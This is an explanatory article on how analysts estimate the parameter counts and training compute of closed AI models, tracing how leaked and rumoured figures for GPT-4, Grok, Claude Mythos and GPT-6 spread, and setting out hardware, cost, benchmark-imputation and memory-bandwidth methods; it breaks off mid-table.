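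| Layout | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz, one expert per token | 1.76 trillion | 220 billion | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hotz, two experts per token | 1.76 trillion | 440 billion | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hotz, all eight on every token | 1.76 trillion | 1.76 trillion | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| SemiAnalysis, two of 16 experts | 1.83 trillion | 277 billion | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

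With two experts per token, Hotz's layout would have taken about 60% more compute than SemiAnalysis's. The total of 1.8 trillion parameters alone gives no reason to prefer either layout.

The two accounts may also come from the same source. SemiAnalysis's 16 experts make eight pairs, and at 111 billion parameters per expert, each pair has 222 billion, almost exactly Hotz's figure for each of his eight. The number 16 also appears in both accounts, for experts in SemiAnalysis's and "inferences" in Hotz's. Hotz could have heard a garbled description of the design that SemiAnalysis later reported in full. This is a guess, but if it's right, the two accounts count as only one source.

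Later retellings mixed the versions. KDnuggets' *GPT4 details leaked* (2023) gave GPT-4 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers and, a paragraph later, eight models of 220 billion each. It also gave GPT-3 a trillion parameters, nearly six times the real number, and called GPT-4 ten times larger than GPT-3, which by its own figure would make GPT-4 10 trillion. The summary line above Thompson's copy of the thread lists 15 experts of 120 billion parameters, while the thread itself lists 16 of 111 billion. A table at the top of the same page lists GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters and "5.7x bigger than GPT-3", but the ratio and the footnote both correspond to Semafor's figure of 1 trillion.

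### The sizes in a Microsoft medical paper

In December 2024, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington posted a preprint about finding errors in clinical notes. *MEDEC* (2024) tests several commercial models and puts a size next to most of them:

| Model | Size in the preprint |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 8 billion |
| o1-mini | about 100 billion |
| ChatGPT | about 175 billion |
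| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 175 billion |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion |
| o1-preview | about 300 billion |
| GPT-4 | about 1.76 trillion |

Readers took this for inside information because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and a close partner, but the preprint doesn't support that reading. Directly under the list, it says that the estimates were "mined" from public articles and that it cannot vouch for them. A footnote lists five web pages, starting with Thompson's and including newsletters and blogs. The preprint is also not very careful about the models' identities. It gives GPT-4o-mini a version label that belongs to GPT-4o, and it puts Gemini 2.0 Flash in the group of models with 100 to 300 billion parameters without estimating its size.

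The figures spread anyway. In April 2025, *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) presented them as "previously unknown model sizes" and called the list "an incidental information leak", although the attached screenshot included the disclaimer. By then the sizes were associated with a respectable institution, though some had probably started as Thompson's own estimates. The figure of 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4 appears at the top of Thompson's GPT-4 page and is Hotz's total.

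AI research tools can speed up this kind of laundering. *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?* (R-bloggers, 2025) describes using OpenAI's Deep Research to look for the parameter counts of closed models. The tool confidently reported that GPT-4o mini was about the size of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama. The post traces that claim to a passing reference in a medical preprint, and from there to a loose comparison in an email from OpenAI. The 8-billion figure in *MEDEC* may have started the same way.

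Other estimates for the same models disagree sharply. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used speed and price to guess that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has around 400 billion parameters, more than twice the figure in the preprint. An earlier Microsoft paper, about models for writing code, listed the model behind the free ChatGPT at only 20 billion, as The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* reported. The two Microsoft papers differ almost ninefold on what readers would take to be the same product, so at most one figure can have come from someone who knew the model's size.

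The medical paper, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. The published version lists the same commercial models as the preprint but gives no sizes. The preprint is still online with its original table, so people who cite it for parameter counts are citing figures that the published version dropped.

### Grok's 3 trillion

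In one case, the developer of a leading closed model has given its size. On 15 November 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told an investment conference that the company's next model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported this as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Musk said "are based on a 3 trillion parameter model".

Musk is in a position to know, and xAI had already released Grok 3 and 4 when he described them. The 6 trillion figure was for a planned model, and he announced it to investors, whom he had reason to impress. He did not give active parameter counts for any of the three models, so Grok 3's training compute remains unknown.

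Thompson had listed Grok 3 at about 3 trillion parameters since February 2025, and Grok 4 at the same size since July. Thompson (2026), an account of these methods, presents the match as the clearest test that any estimate can pass. It is a real success, but a smaller one than Thompson suggests. Because xAI had described Grok 4 as further training of an existing model, Thompson gave it the same size as Grok 3, so the two matches amount to one correct guess. Thompson's figures also have wide margins, with "2T" meaning anything from about 1 trillion to 3 trillion. An exact match is more than can be expected from the method, and is partly due to luck and round numbers.

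It also isn't clear what the match validates. Thompson combines prices, test scores, chip supplies and comparisons with open-weight models with rumours and private conversations with several labs, which in some cases "directly" shape an entry. For Grok 3, the page cites benchmark results and xAI's cluster of more than 100,000 H100 chips. If a private tip also helped, the match is evidence that Thompson has good contacts, and it wouldn't carry over to labs where those contacts are worse. A fairer test would count every estimate that developers later confirmed or contradicted, but too few developers have disclosed anything for anyone to run it yet.

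### Ten trillion parameters, for three different models

A rounder parameter count began to circulate in 2026. On 26 March, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quoted the draft's description of a new tier of model named Capybara, apparently the same model as Mythos. Anthropic called it "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models" and expensive to run. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing such a model and blamed human error for the leak. The article contains no parameter count.

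That month a claim also spread that "Claude Mythos 5" had 10 trillion parameters. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter*, an entry on a news aggregator, traced it to the gadget site Geeky Gadgets and found no announcement, press release or technical paper from Anthropic to support it. It is unclear whether Geeky Gadgets had a source or made up the number after seeing the model described as "larger".

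The leaked draft supports only the claim that Mythos is larger than Opus, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. Thompson estimates that Opus 4.6 has about 5 trillion parameters, which would make 10 trillion a plausible size for the next tier, but plausible numbers are easy to invent. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5 without giving its size either.

By the summer, the rumoured figure of 10 trillion parameters was being applied to OpenAI. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article published in early August on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gave it as the size of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. The article attributed the figure to unnamed people who had posted in July. For the release date, and for a later model codenamed Doug, it relied on ChrisGPT, an account that posts AI leaks on X. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026), published on the news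 portal ifeng on 31 August, reported that a new model called Bel had finished pretraining and had as many as 10 trillion parameters. The outlet Xinzhiyuan wrote both articles and used ChrisGPT as a source in each, but the two accounts don't match.

| | Wallstreetcn, early August | ifeng, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 10 trillion parameters | GPT-6 Astra | Bel, the generation after GPT-6 |
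| Doug | a later and larger model that is "not GPT-6" | the base model for Astra and GPT-6 |
| Doug's pre-training | still to come | complete |
| Spud | an earlier base model of "about 4T token" | not mentioned |

The entry for Spud is garbled, since it gives the model's size in tokens. The leakers may have meant 4 trillion parameters, or someone may have mistaken the amount of training data for the model's size. Four trillion tokens would be less than a third of GPT-4's supposed training set. The August article also reports that OpenAI had completed no full-scale pre-training of a new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a large intermediate base model called Spud.

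ChrisGPT predicted that GPT-6 would arrive in August, and OpenAI released it in early September. The leakers were also right that it had a new base model, since OpenAI has stated that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. They may therefore have had some real information, but neither detail is evidence for or against the 10 trillion figure.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a Chinese gaming site's summary of unnamed foreign media. The summary is unclear about what counts as a unit. It names the NVLink72, a rack of 72 chips, but 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips. Brockman must have meant 100,000 graphics cards, as the headline says.

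Hardware on that scale is compatible with a model of almost any size. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran for 90 days at 35% of their rated 16-bit speed (neither the duration nor the utilisation is public), they would perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirty times the leaked figure for GPT-4. That is enough to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on about 110 trillion tokens, or one with 3 trillion on about 38 trillion. Either model could have 5, 10 or 20 trillion parameters in total. Memory doesn't narrow the range, because just over a hundred of the chips could hold a 10-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

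Brockman's statement does help with the codenames. Wallstreetcn also quoted a commentator on X who thought that OpenAI would probably train Doug on Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The later article says Doug is the base of GPT-6. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 on Blackwell, the commentator and the article can't both be right, and no public information settles which is wrong.

### Separating a leak from a repeated guess

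How often a number appears is a poor guide to whether it is true, because most appearances are copies. The number of people who learned it independently is a better guide, and repeated mistakes help to trace the copies. Any description of GPT-4 that gives the mistaken figure of 560 TFLOP per token derives from the SemiAnalysis article, whatever source it cites. An exact figure of 1.76 trillion parameters usually comes from Hotz. The many pages that give GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters can be traced in this way to Hotz, SemiAnalysis and perhaps Nvidia, and these sources may not be independent of each other.

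Checking whether a leak's figures agree with each other is more useful for rejecting the leak than for confirming it. Invented figures can be made to agree too, and people who fill gaps in a leak by calculation make it look more consistent than the information they had. A lone "10 trillion" can't fail this check because there are no other figures to compare it with. A leak that gives the number of layers, the number of experts and the batch size therefore deserves more trust than a single round number, even if some of the details turn out to be wrong.

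A developer's known hardware sets an upper limit on how much compute it could have used. Hardware information could rule out a claim that requires more chips than the developer had, or a chip that didn't exist yet. It is much less useful for checking total parameter counts, which rumours nearly always give.

A statement confirms a rumour only if it comes from someone who knows the facts and refers to the same quantity. Musk's statement confirms Grok's total size, and Nvidia's slide might confirm GPT-4's. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is a new model confirms one part of a rumour but not the model's size.

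For GPT-4, an analyst can reasonably use a total of about 1.8 trillion parameters. A training compute range of 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP covers both SemiAnalysis's layout and Hotz's, whether Hotz's uses one or two experts per token. This range assumes 13 trillion training tokens, a figure only SemiAnalysis reported. Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters can go into a dataset as a disclosed total, with the active count left blank. The sizes in the medical preprint and the three 10-trillion claims belong in a dataset only as a record of what people believed.

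## Estimating training compute from hardware, spending and benchmark scores

Hardware details like those in the GPT-4 leak are one of several starting points for estimating a model's training compute. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,000 AI systems. If a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI records the figure. Otherwise, its analysts try to calculate it from the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the money spent. When they know none of these, they infer it from the model's benchmark scores. The estimates get less reliable in roughly that order.

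### Parameters and tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database's methods, gives a general form of the approximation C ≈ 6ND:

training compute = 3 × FLOP in one forward pass × training examples × passes through the data

The factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. Epoch AI prefers this method to a hardware estimate when it has enough information for both, because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

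Estimates based on model size and on hardware can be compared for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used around 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about two months. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and if Meta's chips achieved 40% of that, they performed about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by 13%, which could be due entirely to rounding the training time to two months.

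Nobody outside the companies can calculate training compute from parameter and token counts for the leading closed models. In 2025 Epoch AI published a list of 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. None of its figures for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google came from parameter and token counts.

### Chips, speed and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

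training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating in operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that rating the chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30% to 50% for large training runs, so a wrong guess within that range changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7 at most.

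OpenAI wrote that it trained one version of ImageGPT, an early image model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work that 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips do in a day. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 is capable of 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Peak speed, one of the four inputs, depends on the number format used in training. MedBERT, a medical model, took one V100 a week to train, but its developers didn't report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI notes that this alone could change the estimate fourfold. Nvidia advertises the H100 at about 2,000 trillion operations per second, but that speed requires a kind of sparse arithmetic that developers don't use for this training, so using the advertised figure doubles the estimate.

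Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the training hardware and duration. The hardware details that leaked from the article by Patel and Wong, and that *GPT-4 Tokens* reposts, lead to almost the same answer. With the middle of the leaked ranges for utilisation and duration,

25,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute probably comes from the same source as the leaked figure of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. In its guide, Epoch AI describes the estimate as based on "secondhand reporting" about duration and hardware. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) used the same database and gave GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, exactly the range in the leak. OpenAI has published neither the number of chips nor the duration. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore almost certainly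 calculated from the leaked hardware details, so it can't confirm the leaked figure, and if the leak is wrong, the estimate is wrong too.

The length of the training run is often the least certain input. Google disclosed that it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on its TPU v4 chips, and outside estimates of how many it used range from about 57,000 to 77,000. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform between 1.6 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP a month. The uncertainty about the number of chips therefore changes the compute estimate by about a third, while assuming a six-month run instead of a three-month one doubles it. Epoch AI combined the hardware evidence with benchmark scores to reach an estimate of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

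Two news reports on GPT-6 Astra also omit the length of the training run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the run its largest, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that Nvidia's chief executive put the number of GPUs at 100,000. At about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each, 100,000 Blackwell chips would perform 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation, or 1.8 × 10^27 in 165 days at 50%. Part of the run was presumably reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating text and usually achieve a smaller share of their rated speed, so even the lower estimate may be too high.

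### From dollars to FLOP

Executives sometimes give a rough cost for a model when they won't give anything technical. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculated the cloud cost of a training run as the price per chip-hour multiplied by the number of chip-hours. Turning their formula around gives an estimate of compute:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

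Anthropic contacted Interconnects to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, according to *GPT-4.5*, Interconnects' article about OpenAI's model. The table shows how much training compute Anthropic could have bought for that amount if it trained the model on H100 chips. It uses prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the range Epoch AI used to estimate OpenAI's spending for 2024.

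| Cost of the run | Price per H100-hour | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $3.00 | 30% | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| $30 million | $2.00 | 40% | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $50 million | $2.00 | 40% | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $90 million | $1.50 | 50% | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

All four rows fit the same phrase, but the first and last differ by a factor of fifteen. Epoch AI gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 and listed the model at 3.4 × 10^25, close to the geometric mean of those bounds. Anthropic's other remark, about 10^26 FLOP, is arguably more useful than the dollar figure because it rules out the last row. The choice of H100s is also an assumption, since Anthropic rents Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

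Costs can also measure different things. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4 at $40 million, but this is an amortised cost, meaning the value that the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it for the run, plus electricity. They approximated the hardware part as

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 reflects how fast AI chips lose value as better ones appear. Renting the same chips from a cloud company costs about twice as much on average. Buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, by their estimate, and the amortised hardware cost of the whole project, including experiments, was about $90 million. Someone who divided each of these by the leak's price of $1 per A100-hour, with 34% utilisation, would get 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the $40 million, 3.4 × 10^25 from the $90 million and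 3.1 × 10^26 from the $800 million. An executive who says that a model "cost" a certain amount rarely explains which kind of cost it was.

Cottier and colleagues could check their cost estimates against only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, an open replication of GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Their cloud method gave $1.5 million and their amortised method $700,000. An analyst who worked backwards from the true cost to estimate compute would overestimate it by about a third using the same cloud prices, and by a factor of 2.8 using amortised prices.

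The other was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an international research project with a grant of €3 million. The final training run used 37% of the project's energy, so dividing the whole grant by the price of chips would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of 2.7. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model usually takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run.

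GPU prices also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. At the higher price, the same budget buys about 23% less chip time, so dividing a 2026 cost by a 2025 price overstates the compute.

### Imputing compute from test scores

When a developer has revealed nothing about a model's size, hardware or cost, Epoch AI sometimes uses benchmark imputation, which estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is possible because models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

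Epoch AI starts by collecting benchmark results for models whose training compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores. A sigmoid suits test scores because they start near the level of guessing, climb, and flatten out as models approach full marks. Its usual form is

score = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

where a is the score from guessing, b is the highest possible score, m is the middle of the climb on a logarithmic scale of compute, and k is its steepness. To estimate an unknown model's compute, the analyst reads the curve the other way:

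log₁₀C = m + (1/k) × ln((score − a) / (b − score))

Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question, so that a is 25% and b is 100%, and that the fit gives m = 25 and k = 1.5. A score of 70% then implies 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and 72% implies 2.2 × 10^25, while 95% implies 5.7 × 10^26 and 97% implies 1.3 × 10^27. A two-point increase in score raises the estimate by about a fifth in the middle of the curve but more than doubles it near the top. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore almost useless for estimating training compute.

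Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from each benchmark and takes the median, which reduces the effect of any single test that suits a model unusually well.

Developers have learned to get better results from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old or inefficient reference models would overestimate the compute used to train an efficient model. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI kept only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It assumed that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

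To measure the error, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data one at a time, refitted the curves, and estimated the removed model's compute from its benchmark scores. It also removed the three Llama 3 models together.

| Held-out model | True compute | Estimated compute | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
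| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B, held out alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that uses only test scores. However, these figures come from only seven estimates, five of which were too high. The choice of reference models can also change an estimate almost twofold. The largest Llama appears twice, and its estimate rises from 2.6 to 4.6 × 10^25 when the smaller Llama models are removed from the reference set.

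DeepSeek-V2, which has the largest error, is a mixture of experts, while Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 72B are dense. A mixture of experts can reach a given loss with less compute, so curves fitted mainly to dense models would overestimate its training compute. If this explains the error, estimates for several closed models could also be too high, because those models are known or thought to be mixtures of experts. One model is weak evidence for this explanation, though.

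### Where imputation fails

Benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to the training compute of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI doesn't impute training compute for models like OpenAI's o1 and o3 because part of their performance comes from the compute they use while answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 43 on the firm's index at the lowest reasoning effort and 57 at the highest. A curve that infers training compute from scores would therefore give two very different estimates for the same model.

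Reasoning training has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, though Epoch AI cautioned that the number is rough and depends on the benchmark. If it is even roughly right, curves fitted to older models would overestimate a reasoning model's training compute by several times.

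Ordinary progress causes the same bias more slowly. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI declined to impute a compute value for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. The model came out later than those with imputed values, so its true compute would probably be lower than its scores implied.

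The rate at which the bias grows is disputed. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the more reliable compute estimates in Epoch AI's database and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 44-fold a year. At that rate, using reference models only six months old would make the estimate nearly seven times too high. Even at a threefold fall per year, reference models from 2024 would be badly out of date for a model released in late 2026.

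Imputed figures can also make an analysis circular. If a researcher imputes GPT-4o's compute from its scores and then plots score against compute for many models, GPT-4o will lie close to the curve because its compute figure came from that curve. The relationship will then look tighter than it is. Imputed figures also distort studies of whether developers are getting more from their compute. Imputation assumes that the unknown model is exactly as efficient as the reference models, so it hides any improvement in efficiency.

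Epoch AI therefore tells users to leave imputed values out of any study of how scores depend on compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter these values out. Doing so tends to remove the best models. Denain's plots, for example, omit many of the top performers, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Imputed values are more defensible in a study of how compute grows over time, because such a study uses scores only to impute compute. Epoch AI added 11 imputed values to a comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models, but kept them out of its main dataset because it considered them too speculative.

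### GPT-4.5 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It isn't a reasoning model, so imputation should work on it about as well as on any closed model, and there is enough other evidence to compare with the imputed estimate.

Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its estimate for GPT-4. Many people believed the increase from GPT-4 was bigger. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a newsletter article, described the model's compute as "possibly 10x more" than GPT-4o's. The article based this on OpenAI's remark that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities", which specifies neither GPT-4.5's compute nor a model to compare it with. Ten times GPT-4o's imputed compute would be 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Ten times GPT-4's would be about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which fits OpenAI's past habit of using around 100 times more compute for each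 whole version number, or about 10 times more for half a version.

Epoch AI also estimated the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 in its study of OpenAI's spending, and wrote that it had better evidence about the chips and duration than about the FLOP. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The table converts the low and high estimates into training compute, and uses the geometric mean of each range for a middle case.

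| Basis of estimate | Assumptions | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark imputation | median across benchmarks | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware, low | 40,000 H100s, 90 days, 30% utilisation | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Spending | $200 million, $2 per H100-hour, 40% utilisation | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Tenfold scale-up | ten times 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Hardware, middle | 63,000 H100s, 122 days, 40% utilisation | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
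| Hardware, high | 100,000 H100s, 165 days, 50% utilisation | 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The $200 million is a round number that Epoch AI used in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A footnote there puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which would mean up to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The imputed figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP looks too low. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, it implies that OpenAI's chips ran at only 21% utilisation, and in the middle case at about 10%. About 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a better estimate, although the other rows aren't independent of each other, since Epoch AI supplied most of the inputs.

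The estimated number of chips could also be too low. Epoch AI based it largely on a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which it studied partly through satellite images. But *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company needed more compute than one cluster could supply and "had to go to multicluster training". Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models trained across several clusters. The size of a single data centre doesn't limit the training runs of such models.

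If the true figure is about 2 × 10^26, the imputed estimate was too low by a factor of three, which is within the method's measured error. Progress since the reference models should have pushed the estimate up, so GPT-4.5 apparently scored lower than other models would have with the same compute. Its age may be part of the reason. Interconnects suggested, based on its 2023 knowledge cutoff, that OpenAI had finished training it long before release.

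An error of this size matters most near a threshold. Epoch AI counted Grok-3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 is below that threshold according to the imputed figure, but above it according to nearly all the other estimates.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI attaches a label to each estimate, and it has used two sets of them. In the database, the labels stand for 90% ranges:

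- Confident: within a factor of 3 either way
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of 31

The label covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it describes the most uncertain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor label because its token count is doubtful.

The 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP instead labels nine "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". The high-precision group includes models from Meta, Nvidia, xAI and several Chinese developers, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the speculative models have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. It also named 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't rule out.

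The two sets don't correspond exactly. GPT-4 is "low-precision" on the list, while the database guide uses it as an example of a speculative estimate. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4's training compute between 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's, and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's. Few people who quote 2.1 × 10^25 mention such a range. It is probably too wide for GPT-4, because the leaked details are consistent with one another, but estimates based on this kind of evidence can be very uncertain.

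### The chip fleet as an upper bound

A developer can't use more chips than it has. This gives a ceiling even for a model about which nothing else is public:

maximum compute = whole fleet × peak speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the fleets of five developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. OpenAI's fleet is the best documented because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted power into chips using Nvidia's hardware specifications and assumptions about which generations OpenAI was renting. For the other four, it relied more on financial filings, outside analysts and its own study of data centres. The last column shows the training compute each fleet could supply in 90 days at 40% utilisation if the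 developer used it for nothing else.

| Developer | Fleet in H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Ceiling for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
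| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |

These ceilings are very high. OpenAI's is more than 250 times the estimate for GPT-4, so it rules out little except extreme claims. A realistic limit would be much lower, because OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But the share used for training varies by model, and a company could give an important run far more than usual.

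The ceiling is more useful for older models because fleets were smaller then. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. By the same arithmetic, a 90-day run at that time couldn't have exceeded 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a meaningful limit for GPT-4o, released the following May. For new models, fleet figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

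The four methods can establish little without some help from the developer, as in the case of Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's reasoning as always on, which rules out imputation, and outsiders can't count operations without a parameter count. The only remaining basis for an estimate is Anthropic's hardware fleet, which gives a loose upper limit of several times 10^27 FLOP. Google DeepMind's fleet gives a similarly loose limit for Gemini 4.

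Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. In September 2026, its summary of findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the low hardware estimate for GPT-6 Astra exceeds that, but it depends on a training duration that OpenAI hasn't published.

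## Estimating size from price, speed and API outputs

Customers of a closed model can see its price and measure how fast it generates text. Some developers also return the probability that the model assigned to each token. Analysts use all three to estimate parameter counts because each depends partly on the model's size.

### The memory-bandwidth bound

To produce one token, a chip has to read every parameter that the token uses from memory, and for the next token it has to read them again. This sets a minimum time:

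time per token ≥ (parameters read × bytes per parameter) ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. An H100 has a theoretical bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second, and *Inference economics of language models*, Epoch AI's 2025 paper on the cost of serving models, assumes that 75% of this is achievable.

Suppose a closed model writes 60 tokens per second for each user on one server with eight H100s, and stores each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes). The eight chips read 19.8 terabytes per second, or 330 gigabytes in the sixtieth of a second that each token takes. At two bytes each, that is at most 165 billion parameters. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

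| Assumption | Largest number of parameters read per token |
|---|---|
| Eight H100s, 16-bit storage, 75% of rated bandwidth | 165 billion |
| Full rated bandwidth | 220 billion |
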